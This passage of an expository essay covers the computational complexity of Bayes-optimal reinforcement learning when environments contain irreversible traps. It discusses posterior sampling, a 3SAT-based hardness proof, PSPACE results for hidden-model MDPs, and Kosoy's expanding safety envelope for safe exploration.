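where the sum runs over all hypotheses h and next states t. The best policy for the larger MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original problem.

Bayes-optimal behaviour is hard to compute because there can be so many hyperstates. With A actions and K possible results per step, there are (A·K)^H histories of H steps, and each may leave the agent with different beliefs. For the bird with three levers, there are 6³⁰ histories of 30 steps, or about 2 × 10²³. Only the number of successes and failures of each lever matters, not their order, so these histories reduce to about 325,000 cases. If the levers are independent, the bird can avoid even this calculation. John Gittins showed in the 1970s how to compute an index for each lever separately, so that using the lever with the highest index is always Bayes-optimal.

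This shortcut works only when there is one state. In an MDP with ten states and two actions, the agent may have to keep 200 counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Its current action also determines which counts it can add to later, so it cannot evaluate each action separately.

Kosoy therefore starts with a modest requirement, weak feasibility. Suppose the prior is an explicit list of N MDPs, each with a probability and tables of its transitions and rewards. A goal is weakly feasible if some algorithm achieves it in time polynomial in N and the numbers of states and actions. This is called "weak" because realistic priors are too large to list. For example, an agent unsure about 40 independent yes-or-no facts would need a list of about a trillion MDPs.

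Whether Bayes-optimal behaviour is feasible to compute depends on how strictly it is defined, and *Learning is planning* (2012) distinguishes three versions. Choosing exactly the best action at every step is intractable for general MDPs and priors, and so is choosing an action at every step whose value is within ε of the best. But in many situations an efficient algorithm can come within ε on all but a polynomial number of steps. Kolter and Ng's simple algorithm has a guarantee of this kind, which holds with high probability. A limited number of bad steps barely reduces the total reward of a far-sighted agent that can recover from its mistakes, but if the agent can fall into a trap, one bad step may be enough to lose all future reward.

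### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, or PSRL, avoids planning over beliefs. In each cycle, the agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs, computes the best policy for it, follows this policy for a while, and updates its beliefs on what it observed. Versions differ in how long a cycle lasts. In *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the agent draws a new hypothesis each time it returns to a chosen reference state. All versions need only polynomial time per cycle when the hypotheses are an explicit list of MDPs, because computing the policy means solving a single known MDP, and updating the beliefs takes one multiplication per hypothesis for each observation and then rescaling.

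Suppose the bird knows that one lever gives 0.5 per step, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a second lever gives 0.6 and a 0.8 chance that it gives nothing. A far-sighted Bayes-optimal bird tries the second lever immediately. A posterior sampler tries it only when it draws the favourable hypothesis, which takes five draws on average. It then learns which hypothesis is true and acts optimally from the next cycle on. The sampler loses a few cycles' worth of reward by waiting, but the weight of those cycles goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

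In general, a hypothesis that overestimates its policy's reward loses probability once the agent follows that policy and gets less than predicted. A hypothesis can also underestimate other policies, so that the agent gets the predicted reward but misses a larger one. The agent corrects this when it samples the true hypothesis, which it keeps doing from time to time. With finitely many hypotheses and no traps, the total loss from these errors stays small compared with the agent's horizon, 1/(1−γ), so the Bayesian regret goes to 0. Since a policy's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy is never larger than its Bayesian regret, posterior sampling is asymptotically Bayes-optimal.

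Kosoy's essay *Dimensional regret without resets* proves a bound on Bayesian regret under the assumption that the agent cannot lose long-term value at all. Kosoy's earlier results assumed only that the agent could not lose long-term value in expectation. That weaker assumption allows an unavoidable coin toss between Heaven and Hell, since no action there is worse than any other, but the stronger one rules it out.

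A posterior sampler eventually acts on every hypothesis it has not ruled out, which becomes fatal when there are traps, as in Taylor's example of the nuclear war. Suppose the agent that can stay still for 0.5 per step or lift its arm is now 99% sure that lifting leads to Hell, and that otherwise lifting gives 0.6 per step. The Bayes-optimal policy is obviously to stay still. A posterior sampler draws the safe hypothesis once in a hundred cycles on average, and then lifts its arm. It learns nothing by staying still, so the 1% never shrinks. Suppose each cycle lasts 1/√(1−γ) steps, so that a more far-sighted agent has more cycles in which to learn. The sampler's expected reward is then 0.45 at γ = 0.99, 0.25 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.05 at γ = 0.999999. As γ approaches 1, it falls to 0.006, compared with 0.5 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

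So posterior sampling gets worse here as the agent looks further ahead. It doesn't walk into every conceivable trap, because it never takes an action that all its remaining hypotheses advise against. But if a hypothesis that recommends the fatal action keeps some fixed probability, the sampler will eventually follow it. (Kosoy later repaired the algorithm by letting the agent delegate decisions to an adviser.)

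### Kosoy's question and its answer

After the argument with Taylor, Kosoy asked whether asymptotic Bayes-optimality is still weakly feasible when there are traps, using some algorithm other than posterior sampling, which achieves it when there are none. The known hardness results for random transitions ruled out only algorithms that are exactly Bayes-optimal. Kosoy knew of no hardness results for deterministic transitions, and would not have been very surprised by either answer.

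Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Bayes-optimal value to within an error of order 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses, even if every hypothesis is deterministic. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. The approximation problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Very few computer scientists believe such an algorithm exists.

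*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states the result for "a small number of deterministic hypotheses". "Small" has to mean polynomial in the size of the problem, because a fixed number of deterministic hypotheses causes no difficulty. Each observation either agrees with a deterministic hypothesis or rules it out, so the agent's beliefs depend only on which hypotheses remain. With N hypotheses and S states, there are at most S·2^N hyperstates. Ten hypotheses and 100 states give about 100,000, which a laptop can handle. With 100 hypotheses, there may be more than 10³⁰ possible sets of remaining hypotheses.

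### A game that hides a logic problem

A simple construction based on 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem (both NP-hard and in NP), shows why computing Bayes-optimal behaviour is hard. A 3SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions on different variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and at least one of them has to hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause.

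To turn a formula into a learning problem, let the agent walk through n rooms in order. In room i, it sets the variable xᵢ to true or false and gets no reward. Each of the m clauses has a hypothesis that it is the secret clause, with probability 1/m. As soon as one of the agent's choices satisfies the secret clause, the agent goes to Heaven and gets a reward of 1 per step forever. If it leaves the last room without satisfying the secret clause, it goes to Hell.

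The problem has only n+2 states, two actions and m hypotheses, and every transition is deterministic. Each hypothesis is also easy to solve on its own. An agent that knows the secret clause just has to make one of the clause's three conditions true, so the agent's value goes to 1 as γ approaches 1.

An agent that doesn't know the clause learns nothing useful, because while it is in the rooms it knows only that its choices so far have not satisfied the clause, and once it leaves, its choices no longer matter. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to a single truth assignment, fixed in advance. For γ near 1, the policy's value is the share of the clauses that this assignment satisfies. Randomizing cannot improve on the best assignment, because it only averages over assignments.

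Finding the Bayes-optimal policy thus means finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. If a fast algorithm always came within 1/(4m) of the Bayes-optimal reward, we could use it to solve 3SAT. We run it on the game, tell it in each room that it has not yet satisfied the clause, and write down its choices. If γ is at least 1 − 1/(4mn), the delay in the rooms lowers the reward by at most another 1/(4m). For a satisfiable formula, the algorithm's assignments then leave at most half a clause unsatisfied on average, so at least half of its runs satisfy every clause. A few runs will find a satisfying assignment with high probability, and checking one is easy. The error here is of the same order, 1/N, as in the answer to Kosoy's question.

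In a formula with three variables, each clause that uses all three rules out exactly one of the eight assignments. For instance, "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is true" rules out setting all three to false. If the formula contains seven of the eight possible clauses, one assignment satisfies them all, and an agent that uses it always reaches Heaven. If we add the eighth clause, every assignment fails under one hypothesis, so every policy has a 1 in 8 chance of Hell. A person can check all eight assignments by hand, but a formula with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰ of them.

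The hardness disappears if the agent can return from Hell, for example if leaving the last room without success takes it back to the first. The agent can then set every variable to true on the first walk and every variable to false on the second. Any clause that fails on the first walk consists of three negated variables, so it succeeds on the second. The agent reaches Heaven after at most 2n steps without solving any logic problem, and its regret goes to 0. A Bayes-optimal agent might save a few steps by finding an assignment that works on the first walk, but the weight of those steps vanishes.

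The hardness result concerns algorithms that have to do well at moderate horizons. In the argument above, 1/(1−γ) is only 4mn, which is 160,000 steps for 100 variables and 400 clauses. If the agent's computing time may grow with 1/(1−γ), then for any fixed formula there is a γ at which it can try all 2ⁿ assignments before entering the first room, so its shortfall goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. But for 100 variables, this requires an agent that looks about 10³⁰ steps ahead. Without traps, posterior sampling does well at moderate horizons for many priors.

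### How large the error has to be

The unavoidable error is much larger than 1/N. Designers might accept a shortfall of 1/N when N is large, for example if the only problem with a fast algorithm were that it sometimes sent one agent in a thousand to Hell unnecessarily.

Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. In the game with the rooms, the Bayes-optimal value is then close to either 1 or 7/8, and no fast algorithm can reliably tell which. So for any fixed δ < 1/8, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value within δ of the optimum, however many hypotheses there are. In the worst case, no fast algorithm does noticeably better than setting each variable by a coin toss. A random assignment misses a clause only if it gets all three conditions wrong,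 which has probability 1/8, so an agent that tosses coins goes to Hell an eighth of the time, even if a completely safe assignment exists.

Repeating the game widens the gap. Suppose each hypothesis specifies k secret clauses instead of one, each drawn independently from the m clauses. The agent goes through the rooms k times and must satisfy the corresponding secret clause on each walk. One failure leads to Hell. If the formula is satisfiable, a Bayes-optimal agent can use the same satisfying assignment every time and always get through. If no assignment satisfies more than about 7/8 of the clauses, any agent's chance of getting through is at most about (7/8)ᵏ, since earlier walks reveal nothing about later clauses. This is 51% for five walks and 7% for twenty. For any fixed k, the number of hypotheses, mᵏ, is still polynomial in m, and the transitions are still deterministic. So no fast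 algorithm can guarantee any fixed positive percentage of the Bayes-optimal reward unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. With N hypotheses, an agent can always secure 1/N of the Bayes-optimal reward by choosing the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and value and acting optimally for it, but this share shrinks as N grows.

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) use a very similar game in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent may not be able to see the state. An agent with a prior over MDPs faces a special kind of POMDP, in which the hidden part is the true hypothesis and never changes. In one of the paper's constructions, the agent observes nothing. The environment picks a clause at random, and the agent sets the variables one per step. If the agent satisfies the clause, the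 environment picks a new one, and the agent must succeed m² times in a row to get any reward. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent's chance of getting the reward is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is less than e^(−m). Lusena and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal reward for such problems unless P = NP.

Their version doesn't need a theorem like Håstad's, because many repetitions turn a tiny gap into an enormous one. But it relies on drawing a new clause at each repetition. If the hypothesis were fixed, it would have to include all m² clauses, and the list of hypotheses would be far too long to write down. This is why a hardness result for POMDPs doesn't automatically apply to agents that are unsure which of N fixed environments they are in.

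Such theorems rule out an algorithm that is both fast and close to optimal on every problem. Lusena and colleagues also point out that many particular problems may still be easy, and that a designer who gives up the guarantee may find an algorithm that does well on all the problems that come up.

### Checking whether a prior is learnable

The game with the rooms also shows that deciding whether a prior is learnable is hard. An informed agent's value goes to 1 under every hypothesis, so the lowest possible Bayesian regret tends to the fraction of clauses that the best assignment leaves unsatisfied. This limit is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/m otherwise. The prior is therefore learnable exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so an algorithm that decides whether a prior is learnable could solve 3SAT. By Håstad's theorem, even distinguishing learnable priors from those with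 a regret of nearly 1/8 is NP-hard.

This is a problem for Kosoy's hope that an agent in our world can learn enough about each trap before reaching it. Even if a designer could write down the agent's entire prior, checking whether the hope is justified for that prior might take an impractical amount of computing.

It is easier, however, to confirm that a prior is learnable than that it is unlearnable. If a designer already has a safe policy for the game, running it once under each hypothesis is enough to show that the prior is learnable. No comparably short method of proof is known that works for all unlearnable priors, and the existence of one would be almost as surprising as P = NP. A designer who starts from a policy known to be safe therefore has a much easier task than one who must find such a policy for an arbitrary prior.

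### Random transitions and the class PSPACE

If the transitions are deterministic and the horizon is finite, the problem is no harder than the hardest problems in NP. Suppose someone claims that a policy with an expected reward of at least 0.9 over H steps exists. A deterministic policy produces only one history under each of the N hypotheses, so N lists of H actions describe everything relevant about it. Anyone can check the claim by simulating the policy under each hypothesis and averaging the rewards. This check takes polynomial time if H is polynomial in the size of the problem, but choosing among the enormous number of policies is hard.

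In *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes*, Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary (2007) prove a similar result for agents whose actions only provide information, as in medical diagnosis or the game Mastermind. The state of the world never changes. Each test reduces the agent's total reward, and when the agent stops testing, it receives a reward that depends on what it knows. If every test has a fixed answer in each possible world, repeating a test adds no information, so some best policy runs each test at most once. At any step, the worlds can be grouped by the answers they have given so far, and there are at most as many groups as worlds. A policy is therefore short enough to write down, and deciding whether a sufficiently good one exists is NP-complete. Sabbadin and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result, unless P = NP.

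Stopping is irreversible in this problem, even though there is nothing like a cliff. An agent that stops with too little information cannot go back and run the test it skipped.

Random results make the problem even harder. A policy can then produce exponentially many histories under a single hypothesis, so there may be no short way to write the policy down. An algorithm can still compute the best expected reward with little memory by searching the tree of possible futures one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and a few running totals. This places the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

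Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, proved that the problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE. They study the same kind of prior as here, a finite list of MDPs with a probability for each, which they call a hidden-model MDP. Their example is conserving the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each gave a model of how the population would respond to four ways of managing threats such as fire, grazing and feral cats. The managers can see the state of the population but do not know which expert is right.

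The proof starts from a problem in which an agent has to identify the true hypothesis with a limited number of questions. For each question, the agent receives a random answer from those consistent with the truth. Earlier work had shown that this problem is PSPACE-hard. Chadès and colleagues turn each hypothesis into an MDP, each question into an action, and each answer into an observable state. On the last step, the agent names a hypothesis and gets a reward if it is right or a penalty if it is wrong. A good policy for this hidden-model MDP exists exactly when there is a good way of asking the questions.

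The finch problem shows how quickly the computation grows. In a version with only two population states and the four models, a general exact method took 349 seconds to plan five steps ahead on a desktop computer, and a specialised exact method, which uses the fact that the population is visible, took 107 seconds. An approximate method could plan over an unlimited horizon, but after half an hour its estimates were still changing by about 0.055 from one round to the next. A version with 81 population states and only two models was much easier, because having fewer models saved much more time than the extra states added. The specialised exact method planned four steps ahead in 0.6 seconds, and the approximate method's estimates had almost stopped changing after 19 seconds.

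PSPACE-completeness alone would not have answered Kosoy's question, because it concerns the exact optimum, and falling short of that may matter little. For example, *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a POMDP can be PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. The proof relies on the case where the agent never sees the state and has to solve a hard logic problem. Over 20 steps, the chance of this is about one in a million, so an agent that ignored this case would lose very little reward. The game with the rooms is more troubling because the agent can lose an eighth of its reward or more.

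### Guarantees for the worst environment

Most of the 2026 research on lists of environments uses no prior. The goal is instead to find the policy whose lowest expected reward across the listed environments is as high as possible. With the two buttons, tossing a coin is better than always pressing A by this standard, although both policies are equally good under an even prior.

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that computing this worst-case value, even approximately, is PSPACE-complete. Randomising can be necessary, as with the buttons, but for n environments, choosing at random among n deterministic policies is enough. That is why the problem stays in PSPACE when an unknown environment is added to an ordinary POMDP.

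Bovy and colleagues examined which restrictions make the worst-case problem easier. It is NP-complete if all transitions and observations are deterministic, as it is for a single deterministic POMDP. In general it is PSPACE-complete, even if the environments are fully observable MDPs. The same pattern holds under a prior, but neither set of results automatically implies the other. A prior's probabilities are given as part of the problem, whereas a worst-case algorithm also has to find the least favourable prior, which is in effect the one the agent has to prepare for.

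The worst case is hard even with only two environments. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that must reach a goal with at least a given probability in each of two known MDPs, say 0.7 in one and 0.6 in the other. Deciding whether the agent can do this is NP-hard, even if it never visits a state twice except at the end.

However, the problem becomes much easier if, instead of asking for particular probabilities of success, we ask whether the agent can get as close as it likes to certain success in both environments. Raskin and Sankur found that an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for two environments. In one of their examples, an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the two environments, and the agent can repeat the action as often as it wants before making an irreversible choice, as in the test of the two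 buttons. If η is the smallest difference between corresponding probabilities in the two environments, the agent needs memory of order (1/η²) · log(1/ε) to succeed with probability 1−ε.

This question is closely related to learnability. Suppose the goal is a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and an agent that knew its environment could always reach it. Then getting arbitrarily close to certain success in both environments makes the regret go to 0. So for two hypotheses of this kind, we can quickly check whether the prior is learnable, even with traps and random transitions. The game with the rooms shows that this doesn't extend to long lists of hypotheses, unless P = NP.

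### Problems that are easier than the worst case

Hardness results describe the worst problems of a given size, and some problems with deadly mistakes are manageable. In *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, Brunskill (2012) tested a version of the Wumpus world, a standard exercise in which an agent hunts a monster on a grid and can be killed by the monster or a hidden pit. The test had 3,840 possible worlds, each with its own arrangement of pits and monster. A freely available program for POMDPs computed a policy within 0.001 of Bayes-optimal.

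This policy scored 0.656 on average. An algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions with uncertain results scored 0.478, although Brunskill had tuned its bonus for the task. The likely reason is that such a bonus, like optimism, ignores what the agent could lose by exploring. One small game is little evidence of how the method would scale, but it shows that neither traps nor thousands of hypotheses are enough to make a problem intractable. The structure of the problem matters more. In the Wumpus world, a clue usually concerns the squares next to the agent, and the agent can often use it before taking a risk, whereas in the game with the rooms, the agent gets no useful clue in time to avoid the risk.

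Arumugam and Singh try to measure how manageable a problem is. Their information horizon is the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know the true environment, whatever policy it has followed. It can then stop planning over beliefs and use the best policy for that environment. Suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, 3 possible environments and a grid of 1,000 possible beliefs, and the agent plans 10,000 steps ahead. Planning over beliefs for all 10,000 steps takes about 6 billion operations. If the information horizon is 10 steps, about 12 million operations are enough.

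The definition is very strict because it must hold for every policy, including those that avoid learning anything. The agent that can stay still or lift its arm therefore has an infinite information horizon, even though its decision takes one line of arithmetic. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge this and suggest considering only a smaller set of policies.

A short information horizon also doesn't guarantee that planning is easy. We could change the room game so that the agent learns the secret clause as soon as it reaches Heaven or Hell. The information horizon would then be about n steps, but choosing the truth values would be exactly as hard as before. The number of operations still depends on the number of hyperstates, which can grow exponentially within those n steps.

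Treating similar beliefs as the same, by rounding each to a point on a grid, can reduce that number. If every belief is within a distance δ of a grid point, Arumugam and Singh prove that a policy computed on the grid loses at most 4δ(H−1)H² in total reward over H steps. For H = 10, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a δ of about 0.00003. With three hypotheses, a grid this fine has hundreds of millions of points or more, and each further hypothesis multiplies the number by roughly tens of thousands. The guarantee is therefore practical only for very short horizons and very few hypotheses, though a coarser grid may work well on problems where small differences in belief rarely change the best action.

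## Approximations and safe exploration that can be computed

Posterior sampling is fast but leads agents into traps, while Bayes-optimal planning takes only worthwhile risks but is NP-hard. Kosoy has looked for a polynomial-time algorithm between the two that meets two conditions. First, it should guarantee some share of the Bayes-optimal value, with a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more. Second, if the prior contains no traps, it should be asymptotically Bayes-optimal, with nearly the lowest possible regret, and if there are only small traps, the extra loss should be proportional to their size.

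From the guaranteed share, a designer knows how much reward the agent may give up in exchange for speed. The designer can use a proof limiting what other algorithms can guarantee to decide whether to keep looking for a better one. If an algorithm guarantees 60% and nobody can rule out a guarantee of 99%, a better algorithm may exist.

Guaranteeing a fixed share of the optimum is too weak a requirement on easy problems. With three harmless levers, an agent that always gets 7/8 of the optimum would lose an eighth of its reward forever, whereas posterior sampling eventually loses almost nothing. The condition on small traps prevents a sudden drop between problems without traps and problems with large ones. Posterior sampling already avoids such a drop in the example of the agent that is 99% sure that lifting its arm is harmful. It does badly there only when the harm is large. If lifting the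 arm only lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.49 forever, the sampler ends up with about 0.49, close to the Bayes-optimal 0.5.

### Shares of the optimum

The rooms game, in which the agent sets variables to satisfy a secret clause, has the kind of upper and lower bounds Kosoy wants. Choosing by coin toss in each room achieves 7/8 of the Bayes-optimal reward in the limit, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger constant fraction unless P = NP.

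Other Bayesian planning problems differ widely in how well efficient algorithms can approximate the optimum. For choosing among levers of unknown quality, *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) gives an algorithm that guarantees just under half of the optimum in almost linear time, whereas an earlier one guaranteed an eighth. In active search, where an agent has a limited number of tests to find as many valuable items as it can, no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum. According to *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021), Jiang and colleagues proved this in 2017 by constructing problems in which finding a hidden set of valuable items takes exponential work.

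The repeated version of the rooms game also rules out a fast algorithm that guarantees any fixed share for arbitrary lists of N hypotheses with traps. It does not settle whether a fast algorithm could guarantee much more than 1/N.

These shares depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. If Hell in the rooms game paid 0.9 per step instead of 0, the agent would face the same choices with the same chances, but tossing coins would now earn 98.75% of the optimum. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* avoids this problem by measuring improvement over a baseline π₀, a fixed policy that looks only at the current state:

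share of π = (U(π) − U(π₀)) / (U(π*) − U(π₀))

Here U is the expected reward under the prior and π* is the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose the formula is satisfiable and π₀ sets every variable to true, satisfying half of the clauses. Setting the variables by coin toss then achieves a share of (0.875 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The share is still 0.75 if the reward in Hell is 0.9, because shifting or stretching the reward scale affects the numerator and denominator equally. A positive share also means that the agent beats the baseline, which a positive plain ratio does not ensure.

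Even so, no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed positive share for every prior and every baseline. An assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses is easy to find. If π₀ is that assignment, a fast algorithm that guaranteed a fixed positive share of the remaining improvement could distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where no assignment does much better than 7/8, which is NP-hard. A useful result therefore has to restrict the priors or the baseline. It would describe a family of priors with traps, give a fast algorithm that guarantees some share for all of them, and prove that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, or at least hard under an established conjecture.

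Kosoy considers such a result conceivable because complexity theorists have proved or conjectured the best possible ratio for many other NP-hard problems. Some of these ratios rest on the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables and, given the value of one, allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by guessing one variable's value and following the constraints from there. Khot conjectured that if only 99% of them can hold at once, and each variable has enough possible values, satisfying even 1% is NP-hard.

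The prospects look better for deterministic transitions than for random ones. Kosoy thought optimal ratios were much less likely if Bayes-optimal planning is PSPACE-hard. Chadès and colleagues had already proved in 2012 that finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-hard when transitions are random.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that an algorithm with limited memory but unlimited time can get as close to the optimum as one likes for goals such as reaching a given state. The result requires that the problem's probabilities are written in unary, so that 1/1000 takes about a thousand symbols. Whenever observations make a hypothesis very improbable, the algorithm drops it and solves the smaller problem. This does little harm, because a change in the agent's beliefs changes the best attainable value by at most half the sum of the absolute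 changes in the individual probabilities.

### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy's most concrete proposal sets Bayes-optimality aside and looks for priors that an agent can learn without taking any risks. In the expanding safety envelope, each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that it marks as safe in each state. No marked action may be a trap under that hypothesis, and in every state at least one marked action must be Blackwell-optimal, which means that it is best for every γ close enough to 1. The agent then works in rounds:

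1. It certifies the actions that every remaining hypothesis marks as safe.
2. It chooses among the certified actions at random until it settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting.
3. It learns where those actions lead, and how often, and discards every hypothesis that disagrees.
4. The remaining hypotheses may agree on more actions, so it starts again from step 1.

The process ends when a round certifies no new actions as safe. By then the agent may or may not know enough safe actions to behave optimally. The process fails if the agent reaches a state with no certified action.

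For example, suppose one of two buttons leads to Hell and the other to a workshop. In the workshop, one of two switches starts a machine that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to Hell. There are four hypotheses, one for each combination of right button and right switch. The agent can learn the right button from a notice beside the buttons, and the right switch from a manual in the workshop.

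| Round | Hypotheses left | What the agent can now do safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Read the notice |
| 2 | 2 | Press the right button and read the manual |
| 3 | 1 | Turn the right switch |

Without the manual, the agent would get no further than the workshop.

A designer can work out in advance where this process ends, in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, so the check is weakly feasible. Because the agent picks certified actions at random, it follows a random walk over the states under each hypothesis. Simple graph algorithms find the sets of states where the walk can settle and check whether it can reach a state with no certified action. The sets where it can settle never overlap, so each hypothesis has at most S of them, where S is the number of states. For each set, the designer determines which hypotheses the agent would discard there and which actions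 it would then certify, and repeats the analysis.

Kosoy sketches an argument that later rounds do not multiply the cases. If a later walk can reach one state of a set already on the designer's list, the designer can assume that it reaches the whole set. This may remove some of the better outcomes from the list, but it adds no outcomes and keeps the worst. A Bayes-optimal planner may have to consider up to 2^N sets of remaining hypotheses because it has to choose which risks to take and in what order, whereas an agent that explores certified actions at random does not make those choices.

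Checking learnability in general is harder. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success in every environment on a list, although this takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of environments. Bordais and Raskin show that the same holds for an agent with a prior that gives every environment a positive probability.

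The faster check misses some learnable priors, and its result depends on how many harmless actions the hypotheses mark. For example, a game might have three rooms and two possible secret clauses, "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Setting x₁ to true satisfies both clauses, but setting it to false is not a trap under either hypothesis, because the agent can still succeed in a later room. If the hypotheses mark every action that is not a trap, the agent may set both x₁ and x₂ to false and reach the third room, where the safe action depends on which clause is the secret one. If they mark only Blackwell-optimal actions, the agent sets x₁ to true at once and goes to Heaven.

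When a prior fails the check, a designer could look for the most probable set of hypotheses that passes it. Kosoy speculates that the unique games conjecture applies to this search. Checking whether the process works for all the hypotheses is easy, like checking whether all the constraints in one of Khot's puzzles can hold at once, so finding the most probable set that passes may be hard in the same way. Kosoy hopes that a fast algorithm could still find a set whose probability is within the best possible ratio of the maximum. So far this is only an analogy. To prove the connection, someone would have to show how to turn any such puzzle into a prior, so that constraints that can hold together become hypotheses that the agent can safely learn.

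### The cost of refusing every risk

An agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.5 per step forever, or take a test that reveals how to receive 1 per step forever. It assigns probability 0.01 to hypotheses under which the test leads to Hell. The test is a trap under those hypotheses, so an agent that takes only certified actions stays at 0.5. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the test, for an expected reward of about 0.99 per step.

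An agent that knew the truth would earn 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 on average. The prior is therefore not learnable, but the Bayes-optimal agent's regret is only 0.005, while the cautious agent's is 0.495. The cautious agent would stay even if staying paid 0.001, so the safety envelope does not guarantee any fixed share of the Bayes-optimal value. The envelope also violates the condition on small traps, because the agent would refuse the test even if the only danger were a permanent drop from 0.5 to 0.499.

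In return, no cautious agent ends up in Hell as long as the truth is among its hypotheses, whereas one in a hundred Bayes-optimal agents does. This matters if ruin is worse than its assigned reward reflects, for example because it harms people whose losses are left out of the reward. If ruin counts as −R per step instead of 0, the test is worth 0.99 − 0.01R, which is less than 0.5 once R exceeds 49. A Bayes-optimal agent with the correct value of R would then refuse the test too. The case for the cautious agent is strongest when designers do not trust their own estimates of R or of the probability of ruin.

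The cautious agent's behaviour also depends on whether the 1% is its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true or a chance within each hypothesis. If every hypothesis gives the test a 1% chance of leading to Hell, the test is worth 0.99 under all of them. The test is then not a trap, and the agent can certify it, although the probability of reaching Hell is still 1%.

### When no action is certain to be safe

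With a rich prior, the safety envelope is too strict. For every untried action, AIXI's class contains a computable environment that agrees with everything the agent has observed and in which that action leads to Hell. Experience never rules out all these environments, so the agent never certifies a new action as safe. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that an agent with a rich prior can discover safe actions only approximately, and suggests a weaker guarantee that whenever the agent's current beliefs are close to a prior for which the envelope works, the agent should do correspondingly well from then on.

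The distance measure in Bordais and Raskin's algorithm shows what such a guarantee could look like. Suppose the agent's beliefs differ by ε from a simpler prior for which it can find the best policy, and let V be what that policy earns under the simpler prior. Under the agent's real beliefs, the same policy earns at least V − ε, and no policy earns more than V + ε. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε by using the simpler prior. In the test example, leaving out the dangerous hypotheses changes the beliefs by 0.01, so the agent can take the test and fall short of the optimum by at most 0.02.

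Small risks add up, however, as they do for the delivery robot that keeps crossing the crowd, so an agent that ignores them one at a time needs a limit on its total risk. Kosoy has sketched an assumption about the world that would provide this limit. It involves a sequence of increasingly powerful algorithms, each of which rarely falls into traps once it has learned from its predecessors' experience. If the first algorithm falls into a trap once in a million steps and runs for 10,000 steps, it has a 1% risk of ruin. If each successor has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2%.

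An agent can also certify more as safe if its designers narrow the prior with an assumption about the world. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume that safety changes gradually from place to place. They simulate a Mars rover that knows where each move will take it but not which ground is too steep. The rover starts on safe ground and measures the slope as it goes. It certifies a new square only if it can get there and back over certified ground and the square would be safe even with the ground steepening as fast as the assumption allows. In effect, the rover's hypotheses are all the gradually changing terrains that fit its measurements, and it goes only where the ground is safe in all of them.

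In the simulation, the steepest slope that is safe for the rover is 29 degrees, a gradient of 0.55, and the gradient is assumed to change by at most 0.08 per square. If the gradient in one place is known to be at most 0.1, the ground within five squares of it must be safe.

Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never enters an unsafe state and, after a limited number of steps, follows a nearly optimal policy among the safe ones. On real Martian terrain data, it finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time without entering unsafe ground, while an older method took 10.73 seconds and entered unsafe ground once. The paper also reports that the new algorithm certified nearly three times as many states, but this comparison is hard to interpret because its figure of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 squares on the map.

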